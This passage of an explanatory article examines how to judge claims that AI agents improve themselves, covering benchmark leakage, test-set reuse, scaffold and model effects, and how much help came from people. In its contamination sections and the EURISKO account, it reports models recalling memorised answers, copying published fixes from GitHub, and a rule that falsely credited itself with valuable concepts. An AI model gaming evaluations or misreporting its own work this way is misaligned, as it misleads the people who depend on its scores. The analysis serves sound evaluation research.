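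Trace Evolution Bench shows how widely results can vary between runs of the same method. The simplified GEPA used the same DeepSeek model, practice tasks and held-out tasks in all three runs. The agent gained 7.5 points in run 1 and 12.5 in run 2, but lost 22.5 in run 3. Test noise accounts for some of the spread, but in run 3 the agent ended up failing 48% of the tasks it had passed one test earlier, compared with 31% for the frozen control. Retesting the agent from run 2, even many times, would not have revealed that another run could end in such a large loss.

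A rerun of the self-improvement loop has to start from the original agent, with new randomness and no memory of the earlier run. It also has to repeat everything the developers did to reach the published result. If they tried five settings and reported the best, rerunning only that setting doesn't account for the selection among settings.

### Using one test set many times

Held-out tasks are no longer held out once developers use the scores to adjust the self-improvement loop. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) separates three ways in which a loop can accept a change that doesn't help. Within a round, it may pick whichever of several candidates scored highest by luck. Over many rounds, it has many chances to accept an unhelpful change by mistake. Later candidates may also be adapted to the test, because they were shaped by earlier candidates' results.

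Standard statistical corrections deal with noise and selection by requiring stronger evidence when there are more comparisons. They don't deal with adaptation, because they assume that each candidate was chosen without reference to the test data. That assumption fails when an agent has read its scores on the same tasks for fifty rounds.

One remedy is to limit what the test reveals, as SEAL does. Dwork and colleagues introduced the reusable holdout in 2015 for this purpose. An analyst works with open training data and a hidden test set. When the analyst checks a result, a program compares its value on the two sets. If they roughly agree, the program returns only the training value, so the analyst learns almost nothing new about the test set. If they disagree, the result has probably overfitted, and the program returns the test value with random noise added. The analyst can then check many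 more results before overfitting to the test set. The Ladder, another method from 2015, protects competition leaderboards by releasing a new score only when it is a significant improvement.

Sun and colleagues' procedure, REUSE, reveals even less. The loop may use separate development data freely, but the only test-set information it receives is which candidate, if any, replaced the current agent. REUSE bases that decision on the tasks where the two agents' results differ. Suppose a candidate solves 15 tasks that the current agent failed, and fails 5 that it solved. If neither agent were better, each of these 20 tasks would be equally likely to favor either one, and the chance of 15 or more favoring the candidate would be 2.1%.

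That would satisfy an ordinary 5% test, but REUSE spreads its 5% over every comparison that could arise in the whole run. In round t, after p earlier replacements and with K candidates per round, each comparison gets an allowance of

δ = α × wₜ × vₚ / [C(t−1, p) × Kᵖ⁺¹]

where α is the total allowance, wₜ = 1/(t(t+1)) and vₚ = 1/((p+1)(p+2)). The two weights divide the total among rounds and numbers of replacements. C(t−1, p) counts the ways to place p replacements among the earlier rounds, and each replacement could have been any of K candidates.

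This counting accounts for adaptation. The loop receives only the decisions, so the test set can influence its next candidates only through the history of those decisions. For any given history, the candidates are fixed without looking at the test data, so an ordinary test is valid. Because the history can't be known in advance, REUSE divides its allowed error probability among all possible histories. If the total is at most 5%, then with at least 95% probability every replacement in the actual run is a real improvement.

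To see what happens, Sun and colleagues had a small language model tune a program that predicts forest types from map data. Each run had 200 rounds with up to eight candidates per round. The researchers then measured true performance on 50,000 separate examples. These are the results of four acceptance rules with a reused test set of 2,000 examples, over 30 runs:

| Acceptance rule | Final improvement (points) | Accepted changes per run | Accepted changes that did not help, all runs |
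|---|---|---|---|
| Best-scoring candidate, if it beats the current program | 7.04 | 13.0 | 75 |
| Each comparison must pass a 5% test | 6.45 | 6.4 | 4 |
| 5% divided equally among all comparisons | 2.35 | 1.3 | 0 |
| REUSE | 7.02 | 3.2 | 0 |

The worst rule, a search that keeps a population of good programs, accepted 89 useless or harmful changes, 20.7% of all the changes it accepted. REUSE accepted no such changes and made much more progress than the equal division, perhaps because it gives early rounds a larger share of the allowance.

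However, the simplest rule reached the same final performance as REUSE despite 75 bad changes, and its test set overstated the final improvement by only 0.43 points. This fits earlier studies of image recognition and data-science competitions, which often found less overfitting than worst-case theory predicts, as Sun and colleagues note. On a test of this size, the bad changes did little harm to the product. They matter more to a company that claims every update improved its agent, since nearly a fifth of those updates did nothing or made it worse.

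REUSE would be hard to apply to most agents because it needs a large test set. With eight candidates per round, the allowance is 0.16% in round 1 and falls to about two in a billion by round 10, after two replacements. On a 40-task test, a candidate would then have to solve at least 29 tasks that the current agent failed, and still solve every task that the current agent solved. A test of 2,000 tasks is realistic for predicting forest types, where each prediction costs almost nothing. Testing one coding agent on 2,000 tasks would cost nearly $12,000 at the Darwin Gödel Machine's 2025 costs of about $350 per 60 tasks, although prices have since fallen.

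### Leaked answers and faulty tasks

The guarantee also requires that nothing in the test set influenced the agent before the loop began. Public benchmarks often don't meet this condition. For example, the official fixes for SWE-bench Verified's tasks are on the internet, where companies collect training data.

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, which it had helped to create in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives examples of leaked answers. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce parts of some tasks or their official fixes from memory. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini recited the task's description and the exact fix. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the task description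 didn't mention, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software.

OpenAI's staff also examined 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that the description did not specify. One test tried to load a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that gave its function another name would fail. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not ask for.

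The 59.4% applies only to these hard tasks, but that is still 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page gives an earlier estimate of 5% to 10% and now labels the benchmark "Flawed". If none of the 82 tasks could be solved from their descriptions, an agent relying only on those descriptions could score at most about 84%. Yet *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports that the best score on the leaderboard of Vals AI, a testing company, had reached 97% by September 2026, which requires solving at least 67 of the 82. Some of those tasks may have been very difficult but solvable, and a strong model can sometimes guess what a project's developers would have called a function. But remembered answers are an obvious explanation for part of the score.

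Vals AI has since archived the benchmark as saturated, meaning the best models have almost nothing left to gain. An agent that scores 97% can improve by at most 3 points, which is within the range that Bjarnason and colleagues found between identical runs. Researchers can still use the benchmark to compare scaffolds on weaker models, but they can no longer use it to show that an agent built on a leading model has improved itself.

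Leaks inflate some scores more than others. *BenchChecker* (2026) describes a tool for finding contaminated tasks. Removing those tasks lowered the top ten SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11.8% of their value, and by more than 20% on tasks that take a person one to four hours. On Multi-SWE-bench, which covers more programming languages, the drop reached 55.9%. The drop could be partly because the removed tasks were easier for other reasons. However, the drop differed by at most 3.3% among agents that used the same model.

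If benchmark answers leaked into a model's training data, an agent that keeps that model and changes only its scaffold has the same memorized answers before and after, so the leak distorts its gain less than it distorts either score. This protection is lost if the company also switches to a newer model, which may have memorized more answers, or if the loop finds a prompt that helps the model recall them.

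Faulty tests can distort the measured gain even without data leakage. If a self-improvement loop includes feedback on why solutions failed, the agent can learn to satisfy requirements that the tests check but the task descriptions don't state.

SWE-Bench Pro, the successor that OpenAI had advised developers to switch to, soon had similar problems. Its best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, then reviewed all 731 public tasks and repaired or removed 480. Most repairs concerned either the grading software or requirements missing from the instructions. Other tasks were too lenient. In one, a program passed even though its main new function did nothing.

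Agents had also been looking up the answers. One leading model copied published fixes from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, and it solved only 237 of those once the researchers blocked access to the site. In the new version, the agent can connect only to its own model while it works. Claude Opus 5 already solves 99.4% of the 642 tasks remaining there, so scores on this benchmark have little room to improve either.

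Developers can screen for memorised answers, but each method catches only some of them. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic's release notes for Claude Opus 4.7 describe flagging SWE-bench problems that showed signs of memorisation and excluding them from headline scores. *SWE Atlas* itself compares agents' successful solutions with the official ones and finds little textual overlap. This is good evidence against word-for-word recall, but a model could still remember something less specific, such as which file contains the fault. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which models named the right file up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench, compared with up to 53% for files outside the benchmark.

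### What fresh tasks and transfer tests can show

The most reliable protection against leaks is to use tasks that did not exist when the model was trained. *Beyond Passing Tests* reports that two benchmarks, SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live, still add new tasks. LiveCodeBench Pro's latest set of programming contest problems covers July to September 2025, so testing a 2026 model requires collecting newer contest problems in the same way.

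Fresh tasks rule out answers memorised in training, provided the agent cannot look up the solutions online. They also remove any advantage from selection on the old tasks. But the new set may be easier or harder than the last one, so the starting agent or a frozen control has to attempt it too. New tasks can also have faulty tests like the old ones, since they often come from the same kinds of projects.

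Testing an agent on new tasks of a familiar kind does not show how widely an improvement applies. A transfer test measures this with tasks that differ from the practice tasks in a way the evaluators specify. In Trace Evolution Bench, for instance, 12 of the 40 held-out office tasks belong to two kinds of work that do not appear among the practice tasks. Evaluators can also test the agent on another benchmark or in another programming language.

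A gain that transfers to other tasks is strong evidence against overfitting, because luck on one set of tasks, or knowledge of its tests, would rarely help on another. It doesn't show what caused the gain, since a newer model or more computing power would help on both. A gain that fails to transfer is harder to interpret. The agent may have learned the quirks of a test, or something useful but specific. A customer-service agent that has mastered one company's refund rules should handle that company's next refund better, but there is no reason to expect it to improve at other companies.

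## Gains that come from scaffolding, extra computation or a newer model

An agent can score higher on fresh tasks than it did a year earlier without having learned anything, even if the grader is good and there are enough runs to rule out luck. The agent may now use a newer model, engineers may have given it better tools, or it may make five attempts at each task instead of one. All of these changes help the customer, but a company that credits self-improvement has to show how much of the gain remains without them.

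### How much the model and the scaffold matter

Changing only the scaffold can move a score by 10 points or more. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of SWE-Bench Pro in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold. On SWE-bench Verified, different scaffolds moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15.

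Over several years, though, the model matters more. In *Model or Scaffold?*, Bulut (2026) analysed 166 public runs on SWE-bench Verified and split each agent's ability into parts due to the model, the scaffold and the specific pair. For most runs this split is guesswork, because 93 of the 111 models appear in only one scaffold. Among the 35 runs where models and scaffolds overlap, the model accounts for 81% of the variation in ability, the scaffold for 14% and the pair for 5%. These shares are rough, and the scaffold's could be anywhere from 2% to 39%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has much more overlap, the shares are 88%, 8% and 4%.

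Teams chose which models and scaffolds to combine and submit, so these results don't come from a controlled experiment. The shares also depend on how much the models differ. The SWE-bench runs span three years of rapid progress, and a company comparing two scaffolds on models of similar strength could find that the scaffold matters more. But when an agent has improved over a year, a model upgrade is the first explanation to check.

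If a company has changed its agent's model since last year, comparing the agent with a frozen control on the old model can't show that the agent improved itself, because the new model may account for the gain. The company also needs a copy that has the new model but keeps the original scaffold and memory.

### Learning or trying more often

Allowing more attempts raises an agent's score because the same agent can fail a task on one run and pass it on another. In *MemGUI-Bench*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 11 agents that operate Android phones, using 128 tasks, most of which require remembering information across screens or apps. Agents had up to three attempts at each task, which counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. Two of the agents had long-term memory, which keeps lessons from earlier attempts. The table shows the three strongest agents.

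| Agent | Long-term memory | First attempt | Within three attempts | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-S2 | Yes | 27.3% | 49.2% | 21.9 |
| T3A | No | 22.7% | 42.2% | 19.5 |
| M3A | No | 32.8% | 47.7% | 14.9 |

Liu and colleagues attribute Agent-S2's 21.9-point gain over repeated attempts to its long-term memory. But T3A, which has no long-term memory, gained almost as much. *MemGUI-Agent* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, reports that both agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro. A gain over repeated attempts is therefore poor evidence that an agent remembers anything useful.

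Removing the memory is a better test. On a subset of 40 tasks, Agent-S2 solved 45.0% within three attempts with its long-term memory and 25.0% without it. On the first attempt, it solved 27.5% with memory and 17.5% without, so the second and third attempts added 17.5 points with memory and only 7.5 without. Memory evidently helped this agent, although the 20-point difference after three attempts amounts to just 8 tasks.

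In a survey, Jingjing Jiang reports that M3A gained 14.9 points from retries alone and that Agent-S2 lost 20 points. Both effects can be large, but the figures come from different agents and different sets of tasks, so the difference between them is meaningless.

These comparisons give every agent the same number of attempts but not the same number of tokens. Agent-S2, which narrowly beats M3A at equal attempts, used about 41,800 tokens per step, while M3A used about 13,000. When Liu and colleagues gave every agent the same limit on tokens per task, M3A's success within three attempts fell to 21.9% and Agent-S2's fell to zero.

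A budget-matched baseline must match the resource that limits the user. For a new scaffold that solves more tasks at the same or higher running cost, *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) recommends a comparison with repeated attempts or revisions on the original scaffold, using the same total number of runs and the same feedback. The total should include the search for the new scaffold. *Predict Before You Modify* (2026), for example, counts the tokens agents use to evolve as well as those they use on the tasks. A scaffold that makes each task cheaper can eventually recover the cost of its search. A $2,000 search that saves 10 cents per task breaks even after 20,000 tasks.

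Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SEAR*, built such a baseline for agents that write programs to control robots. Each agent worked on a task in one of three ways. It could start from nothing and work for one long session, or it could start from nothing three times, with a third of the time each, and submit the best result. Or it could work for one long session with a library of code and notes from its earlier tasks. This splits the advantage of a learning agent over one that just tries again:

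library − restarts = (long session − restarts) + (library − long session)

The first bracket measures the value of sustained work on one task, and the second measures the value of experience from other tasks. These are the success rates on RoboLab, the hardest set of simulated tasks, for the four models that completed it:

| Model | Best of three short sessions | One long session | One long session with own library |
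|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.1% | 61.9% | 68.0% |
| Kimi-k3 | 6.4% | 30.1% | 51.9% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 48.5% | 46.9% | 42.4% |
| Gemini-3.6-flash | 21.1% | 18.3% | 20.3% |

Kimi-k3 gained 21.8 points from its library, while GPT-5.6-sol did best when it started over and worst when it used what it had saved. Across a larger set of tasks and models, runs with a library beat earlier runs more often than repeat runs without one did, by 8 to 10 percentage points. So some of these agents learn, but a company can't assume that its own agent does.

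Kimi-k3's 6.4% also shows the risk of using a weak baseline. Kimi-k3 submitted a program in only 10% of its short sessions, because 40 minutes was usually too little time to finish one. Almost any improvement loop will look good compared with a baseline that has the same total budget but divides it badly.

### Simple baselines against evolutionary search

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, applied the same kind of test to systems in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and a search procedure chooses which ones to build on. Their main comparison was with ShinkaEvolve, a system from Sakana AI, where Risi works and Gideoni had been an intern. They set it against two much simpler methods:

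- Random sampling asks the model for many independent programs and keeps the best.
- Sequential sampling asks for 20 programs, shows the model three of those that ran, and asks for 20 more. After ten rounds it starts again from nothing. It picks the three at random, so scores play no part until the final choice.

Random sampling, sequential sampling and ShinkaEvolve were each tested on nine mathematical problems, such as fitting 26 circles into a square so that their radii add up to as much as possible. With a budget of $20 per problem, random sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. Sequential sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on four, tied on two and lost on three. The methods therefore did about equally well, even though ShinkaEvolve's extra machinery was supposed to make it better.

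**Expert hints.** ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for the circle problem states the best known result and advises putting larger circles in the middle and smaller ones at the edges. ShinkaEvolve reached its published result in all three runs with this prompt and in one of three with a plain description of the problem. Six runs are weak evidence, because even if the hints made no difference, all three hinted runs would be among the four successes one time in five. The same hints made both simple methods do worse. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that the prompt's writers had watched ShinkaEvolve fail and added advice to correct its mistakes. If so, some of ShinkaEvolve's apparent search efficiency came from human help.

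**A better formulation.** In another problem, the goal is to find a function that makes a certain bound as low as possible. The best published bound had been 0.3523, and all three methods lowered it to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that a program could combine more terms when building the function, and rescaled those terms to avoid numerical errors. With the same $20 budget, all three methods reached 0.3482. This human-written reformulation lowered the bound about 20 times as much as the search had. This is one problem, but on three others, every method did worse when the researchers narrowed the range of allowed solutions.

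**Evolved scaffolds.** In the experiment closest to self-improving agents, three search methods (ShinkaEvolve, random sampling and an older system called ADAS) designed scaffolds to help GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, answer questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition. A scaffold could call the model up to ten times per question. Each method chose scaffolds by their scores on the 2024 competition, and the researchers tested the chosen scaffolds on the 2025 one. The scaffolds from all three methods scored more than 10 points lower on the 2025 questions than on the 2024 ones. They also scored lower on the 2025 questions than a majority vote, which asks the model the same question five or ten times and takes the most common answer.

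The majority vote lost only about 5 points, probably because the 2025 questions were harder. Most of the scaffolds' additional loss looks like the selection bias described earlier, since each scaffold's 2024 score came from only 90 answers. When the researchers ran the chosen scaffolds ten times, the 2024 scores fell and ShinkaEvolve was no better than random sampling. When they gave the most promising scaffolds from random sampling a longer test before choosing one, the chosen scaffold did about as well as a majority vote over ten answers, which needs no search.

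The simple methods also did well on practical programming tasks. Sequential sampling matched or beat AIDE, Weco's research agent, on six of ten machine-learning competitions with a 24-hour limit. Random sampling did so on only two, so building on earlier programs can help. Both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten hard optimisation problems.

The main weakness of the study is that Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once on each of the nine mathematical problems, because of the cost, so any single win or loss could be luck. They used Gemini 2.5 models from 2025. A larger budget might favour the more elaborate system, but they doubt it, citing a later study in which a very simple system competed well at hundreds of dollars per experiment. The systems they tested search for one good program and do not carry experience from task to task, so the results are not evidence that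 memory doesn't help.

*AGL-SKILL* (2026) tested ordinary coding agents, including OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.6-sol, on improving other agents. These coding agents beat the strongest published optimisation method on every benchmark and at every budget. Giving them special procedures to follow lowered their scores more often than it raised them. Runs with a $25 budget beat $5 runs in only two thirds of the comparisons.

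### A worked example

Suppose a customer-service agent solves 40% of test cases in January and 62% in December. During the year, the vendor installed a newer model and let the agent use more computation on each case. The agent also wrote itself a collection of skills and notes, called its evolved state. Engineers changed nothing else.

In December the company tests the new model with January's scaffold and an empty memory. This setup scores 55%, or 59% with the same extra computation as the real agent. Of the 22-point gain, 15 points therefore come from the model, 4 from the extra computation and 3 from the evolved state.

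But this division depends on the order of the subtractions. Suppose the company had tested all eight combinations:

| Invented scores | Original state | Evolved state | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40% | 48% | 8 |
| Old model, extra computation | 46% | 51% | 5 |
| New model | 55% | 60% | 5 |
| New model, extra computation | 59% | 62% | 3 |

The evolved state adds 8 points with the old model and 3 with the new model and extra computation, perhaps because the new model already knows much of what the notes say. The 3 points are more relevant to a customer deciding whether to keep the notes, because the agent would lose that much today without them. The 8 points are better evidence of whether the agent could teach itself something useful in January. Both figures are correct, and neither can be singled out as the true contribution because the three changes affect one another.

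Such interactions between scaffold and model are common in real agents, and they don't always shrink the gain. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best SWE-bench scaffold helped a newer Claude model more than the one it had evolved on. *SciWorkBench* (2026) ran four models in both Claude Code and Codex on scientific tasks, and neither scaffold was consistently better. In Bulut's data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best result, 53%, in a scaffold from the company EPAM. GPT-4o scored 26% in that scaffold, compared with 38% to 39% in two others.

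A company has to run the missing combinations of model and scaffold, because estimates of their scores are not accurate enough. Bulut predicted runs from other runs of the same model and other runs of the same scaffold. Adding up average effects in percentage points missed the real score by 13.7 points on SWE-bench Verified and 12.1 on Terminal-Bench, partly because a scaffold's average also depends on which models people ran in it. His statistical model, which adds effects in log-odds (the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), reduced the errors to 7.4 and 4.1 points, both still larger than the 3 points in the example.

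Comparing an agent's old and new versions requires running each one several times. By the formula of Bjarnason and colleagues, reliably detecting a 3-point difference on a 500-task benchmark takes about four runs of each version. The runs should finish before the old model becomes unavailable. Wang and colleagues could never finish one comparison because the provider of a DeepSeek model retired it partway through their experiments.

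### When the agent's own scaffold counts

A good objection to subtracting the effect of scaffold changes is that a new scaffold written by the agent is itself the self-improvement. Ren and colleagues count the scaffold as part of the agent, and *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) treats the ability to improve a scaffold as worth measuring in its own right. *RSIGym* (2026) describes a run in which Claude Opus 5, asked to improve a system for Terminal-Bench, found that the system handled the command line badly, cut off long outputs and got stuck in loops. Opus 5 fixed these faults in the scaffold and barely changed the model's weights, but it would be strange to dismiss the work for that reason.

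The objection holds if the agent itself found and made the change, the change carries over to later tasks, and the new scaffold beats the old one on held-out tasks with the same model and budget. The worked example allows for this because the evolved state includes the agent's own skills and notes, and the company subtracts only what others supplied. If engineers had also rewritten some of the tools, their changes would need a separate test.

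Matching the budget is the hardest of these conditions to apply because an agent can change its scaffold to use more computation. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents did this by learning to make several attempts and pick the best. This counts as self-improvement in Ren and colleagues' sense, but an operator could have got the benefit of extra attempts by changing a setting, so a fair baseline would also make several attempts. The self-improvement loop can be credited with finding a useful setting and with any gain its scaffold achieves over that baseline.

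Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, examined what rewritten scaffolds achieve that repeated attempts do not. They measured pass@k, the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in k attempts. On LawBench, where a model predicts criminal charges, a rewritten scaffold raised a small model's success on a single attempt by 25 points. The small model then scored 16 points higher than a model six times its size that used the original scaffold. By 11 attempts the larger model had overtaken it, and at 64 attempts the small model did only 3 points better with the new scaffold than with the original. The new scaffold had mostly made the model reliable on cases it could already solve occasionally.

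Reliability is valuable when a customer gets only one answer. A high pass@k helps only if something can recognise the right answer among the wrong ones, and there may be no easy way to do that with legal charges or refund decisions. So the 25 points could be worth paying for, even though the agent had gained little new ability.

A new scaffold sometimes makes new tasks possible. One question in HotpotQA asked about the producer of the film *Blow Out*. With the original scaffold, the agent's second search repeated the question, and in 128 attempts it never found the page on the producer, George Litto. With the new scaffold, the agent searched for the name it had just learned, found the page in 125 of 128 attempts and answered correctly in 122. Retrying with the old scaffold would have been almost useless. But such cases were rare. On the hard questions, the share solved at least once in 128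 attempts rose from 70.7% to at most 73.2%.

In these experiments a separate coding agent rewrote the scaffold, so they show what a better scaffold can do but not whether an agent can write one for itself. Who does the writing can determine whether scores improve. GPT-5.6-sol scored 46.9% on RoboLab without a library, 42.4% with a library it wrote itself, and 60.6% with one written by Claude Opus 5. A vendor that ran GPT-5.6-sol with Opus's library could truthfully report a gain of nearly 14 points from accumulated experience, even though GPT-5.6-sol had not improved itself.

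## How much of the improvement people supplied

Engineers can help an agent just as Opus's library helped GPT-5.6-sol, and vendors often don't disclose how much help their agents had. The newsletter article *Most "self-improving" AI agents don't actually improve* looked at nine self-improving loops in commercial use. Only two of the companies had disclosed enough for an outsider to check their descriptions of the loops.

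### Where people enter a loop

Every self-improvement loop involves some human work, because someone has to start it. Decisions that people make before a run matter less to a claim of autonomy than decisions they make in response to its results. If people choose a benchmark in advance, the agent still has to find out how to score higher, but if they read its results every morning and delete its mistakes, they do part of that work themselves.

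| What people do | Effect on a claim that the agent improved on its own |
|---|---|
| Set the goal | Limits its scope to that goal |
| Build the first agent | Limits its scope to gains over that starting point |
| Choose the tasks | Limits its scope, unless people swap tasks during the run |
| Write the evaluator | Limits its scope, unless people revise the evaluator as they see results |
| Filter proposals | Undermines it, because people do part of the selection |
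| Repair failures | Undermines it, because people make some of the changes |
| Approve releases | Depends on how often they refuse or rewrite a change |
| Choose which run to publish | Leaves that run's autonomy intact but hides how often the loop fails |

People can substantially limit an AI's self-improvement by deciding what it may change. In *Is It Really Possible that AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?* (Schlak, 2026), Zitong Yang, who wrote a Stanford doctoral dissertation on self-improving AI, says that humans still decide which part of the code an AI should improve. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents wrote their own edits, but people set its model, archive and benchmarks.

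Human approval is the hardest case to classify. Suppose an agent drafts ten changes. Three would each raise its score by 1 point, and the other seven would each lower it by half a point. A perfect reviewer would release only the three good changes, and the agent would gain 3 points. If all ten were released, it would lose half a point. The agent wrote all the code either way, but it improves only with the reviewer, unless its own tests would have caught the bad changes. A reviewer who approves nearly everything contributes much less, although a company might describe both kinds of review as "human approval".

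### EURISKO and its inventor

More than forty years ago, Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, estimated how much he had contributed to a self-improving program. His earlier program, AM, had rediscovered arithmetic and prime numbers by applying rules of thumb to basic concepts about sets. After about 200 discoveries, the share of its new concepts that were good fell from 62.5% to less than 10%. Lenat thought that its rules, written for sets, no longer suited the subjects it had reached, so he built EURISKO, which could also experiment on its own rules.

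*Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) describes how EURISKO had its greatest success in 1981, when it designed a fleet for a national tournament of Traveller, a war game in which players spend an imaginary trillion credits on warships. Lenat supplied 146 concepts from the game, such as acceleration and armor. The program then simulated some 10,000 battles over several weeks, adjusting the fleet after each one and turning the lessons into new rules. Its fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armored, easily won against players who mostly brought about twenty agile ships with one enormous gun each. EURISKO won again the next year under changed rules.

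Lenat left Eurisko running every night and read the results in the morning. He encouraged the ideas that looked fruitful and weeded out mistakes. He wrote that the credit for the win should be "about 60/40% Lenat/Eurisko" and that neither could have won alone. By his account, the program produced all the innovative designs, while he spotted some whose value it had missed and caught flawed rules early.

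Ren and colleagues conclude that EURISKO's success depended heavily on its user, who judged its output and pruned unproductive rules by hand. They take this criticism from a 1987 work by Jürgen Schmidhuber, who is also one of the survey's authors. It seems to describe what happened accurately, but it doesn't show what EURISKO would have done alone. Lenat thought the program would eventually have corrected the flawed rules itself, after wasting a great deal of time. If so, part of what he contributed was to speed it up. The 60/40 split is his judgment, and only a run without the morning pruning could have tested it. *Found*, a forum post, reports that the source code of AM, and perhaps of EURISKO, has turned up in public archives, so such a run may still be possible.

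EURISKO also recorded the creator of each concept. At first this was always Lenat, and later it was often the rule that had produced the concept. But the record did not show which person had decided which concepts survived, and the program could edit it. One new rule kept rising in value until Lenat found that all it did was look up the most valuable new concepts and enter itself as their creator.

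Lenat's program EURISKO could edit the code that controlled its own operation, but he admitted in *EURISKO* (1983) that this had "always resulted in bugs".

### Agents that draft and people who release

The newsletter article sums up current commercial practice as "Agent drafts, human ships". Its two checkable examples are Replit, whose agent builds apps from plain-language descriptions, and Tax AI, which OpenAI and the investment company Thrive Holdings built for a network of accounting firms.

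According to the transcript in CEOInterviews' *Amjad Masad on self-improving AI*, Replit's chief executive told a 2026 conference that an internal agent studies user sessions every night, finds faults, and writes changes to the prompts, which then go into production as A/B tests. "That's autonomous now," Masad said.

ZenML's *Closing the Loop* (2026), a summary of Replit's written account, describes more human involvement. The loop reads logs, drafts a fix, tests it and recommends whether to ship it. People choose which problems get the overnight computing budget, maintain the evaluations and decide what to launch. In one case, the loop found that the agent's setup step was failing in a growing number of unusual situations. It wrote a patch and a test, and engineers approved the change and released it the same day.

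The two accounts conflict only if "autonomous" covers deciding what users get, as well as the nightly work of finding faults and drafting fixes. Neither account gives the share of drafts that engineers reject or rewrite, which would show how much their approval matters. Anthropic's *Evaluating and improving Replit Agent at scale* (2026), which advertises a talk by Replit's president, credits the evaluation loop with "compounding overnight gains". One repaired setup step is evidence that the loop finds and fixes real faults, but not that its gains compound.

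OpenAI and Thrive published figures for Tax AI in *Building self-improving tax agents with Codex* (Srinivasan, Shamdasani and colleagues, 2026). They report that it processed 7,000 returns in one season. The share of returns on which it filled in at least 75% of the fields correctly reportedly rose from a quarter at launch to 86% within six weeks.

An improvement begins when an accountant corrects a value before filing. The system compares its draft with the filed return and groups recurring differences. Some of these are real errors, while others reflect an accountant's preference or a figure carried over from last year. After review, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, is given the recurring error to fix, with the source documents and a set of tests. Codex looks for the cause, edits the code, reruns the tests and submits the change to engineers, who decide whether to ship it.

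Accountants would have had to correct the drafts anyway, so using their corrections to develop the product mainly limits the scope of the claim. The engineers' work is a more serious problem for the claim. Srinivasan and colleagues write that production use fuels "autonomous improvement", but also that the work on rental properties needed "substantial engineering oversight" for about six weeks before precision and recall reached 90%, and that most correction early on was manual. They do not say how much of the rise from 25% to 86% came from Codex's fixes and how much from the engineers' own. They also say that Codex may refine the grader, but not whether the same version of the grader produced both percentages. Tax AI evidently got much better, but its makers have not shown how much it would have improved without the engineers.

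### Agents given unpublished research questions

People decided what the tests in Replit's and OpenAI's loops should measure. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied agents that had to decide for themselves what would count as progress. For what they call a shadow evaluation, they took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. An agent worked on each question without seeing the paper, and one of the paper's authors then graded the result like a conference submission.

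One question was whether changes to a language model's weights can control its personality traits separately. The other was how to build a detector that warns when a model for tabular data has become less accurate on new data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional GPU credits and full web access.

The graders rejected both papers, giving the personality paper 2 out of 6 and the detector paper 1. The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. In a survey beforehand, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered the question had expected an agent to get stuck in errors it couldn't resolve. Both graders found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own.

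The agents then gave up on those ideas too soon. The personality agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The detector agent used small experiments to reject six approaches within fourteen hours, then argued that no detector based on the model's inner workings could beat simpler ones. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this "proof by example".

Neither agent started over in response to negative feedback. Their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the same objections as the human graders. In response, the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats. They also lost track of their instructions and resources. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, and both runs ended with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

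Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex to check whether OpenClaw had caused the first agent's problems. The new agent made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending all $3,000 in just over two days. Its experiments were again too small, and its paper contributed nothing new. It did find a realistic dataset, whereas the first agent had mostly worked without one.

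The study is also a good example of how to report human help. Kirgis and colleagues list three interventions:

- They patched a bug in OpenClaw that crashed the agent's session. The patch restarted the session 14 times in the detector run and five times in the personality run.
- They gave both agents an extra 24 hours, which the six days include.
- They asked both agents to rewrite their papers more clearly.

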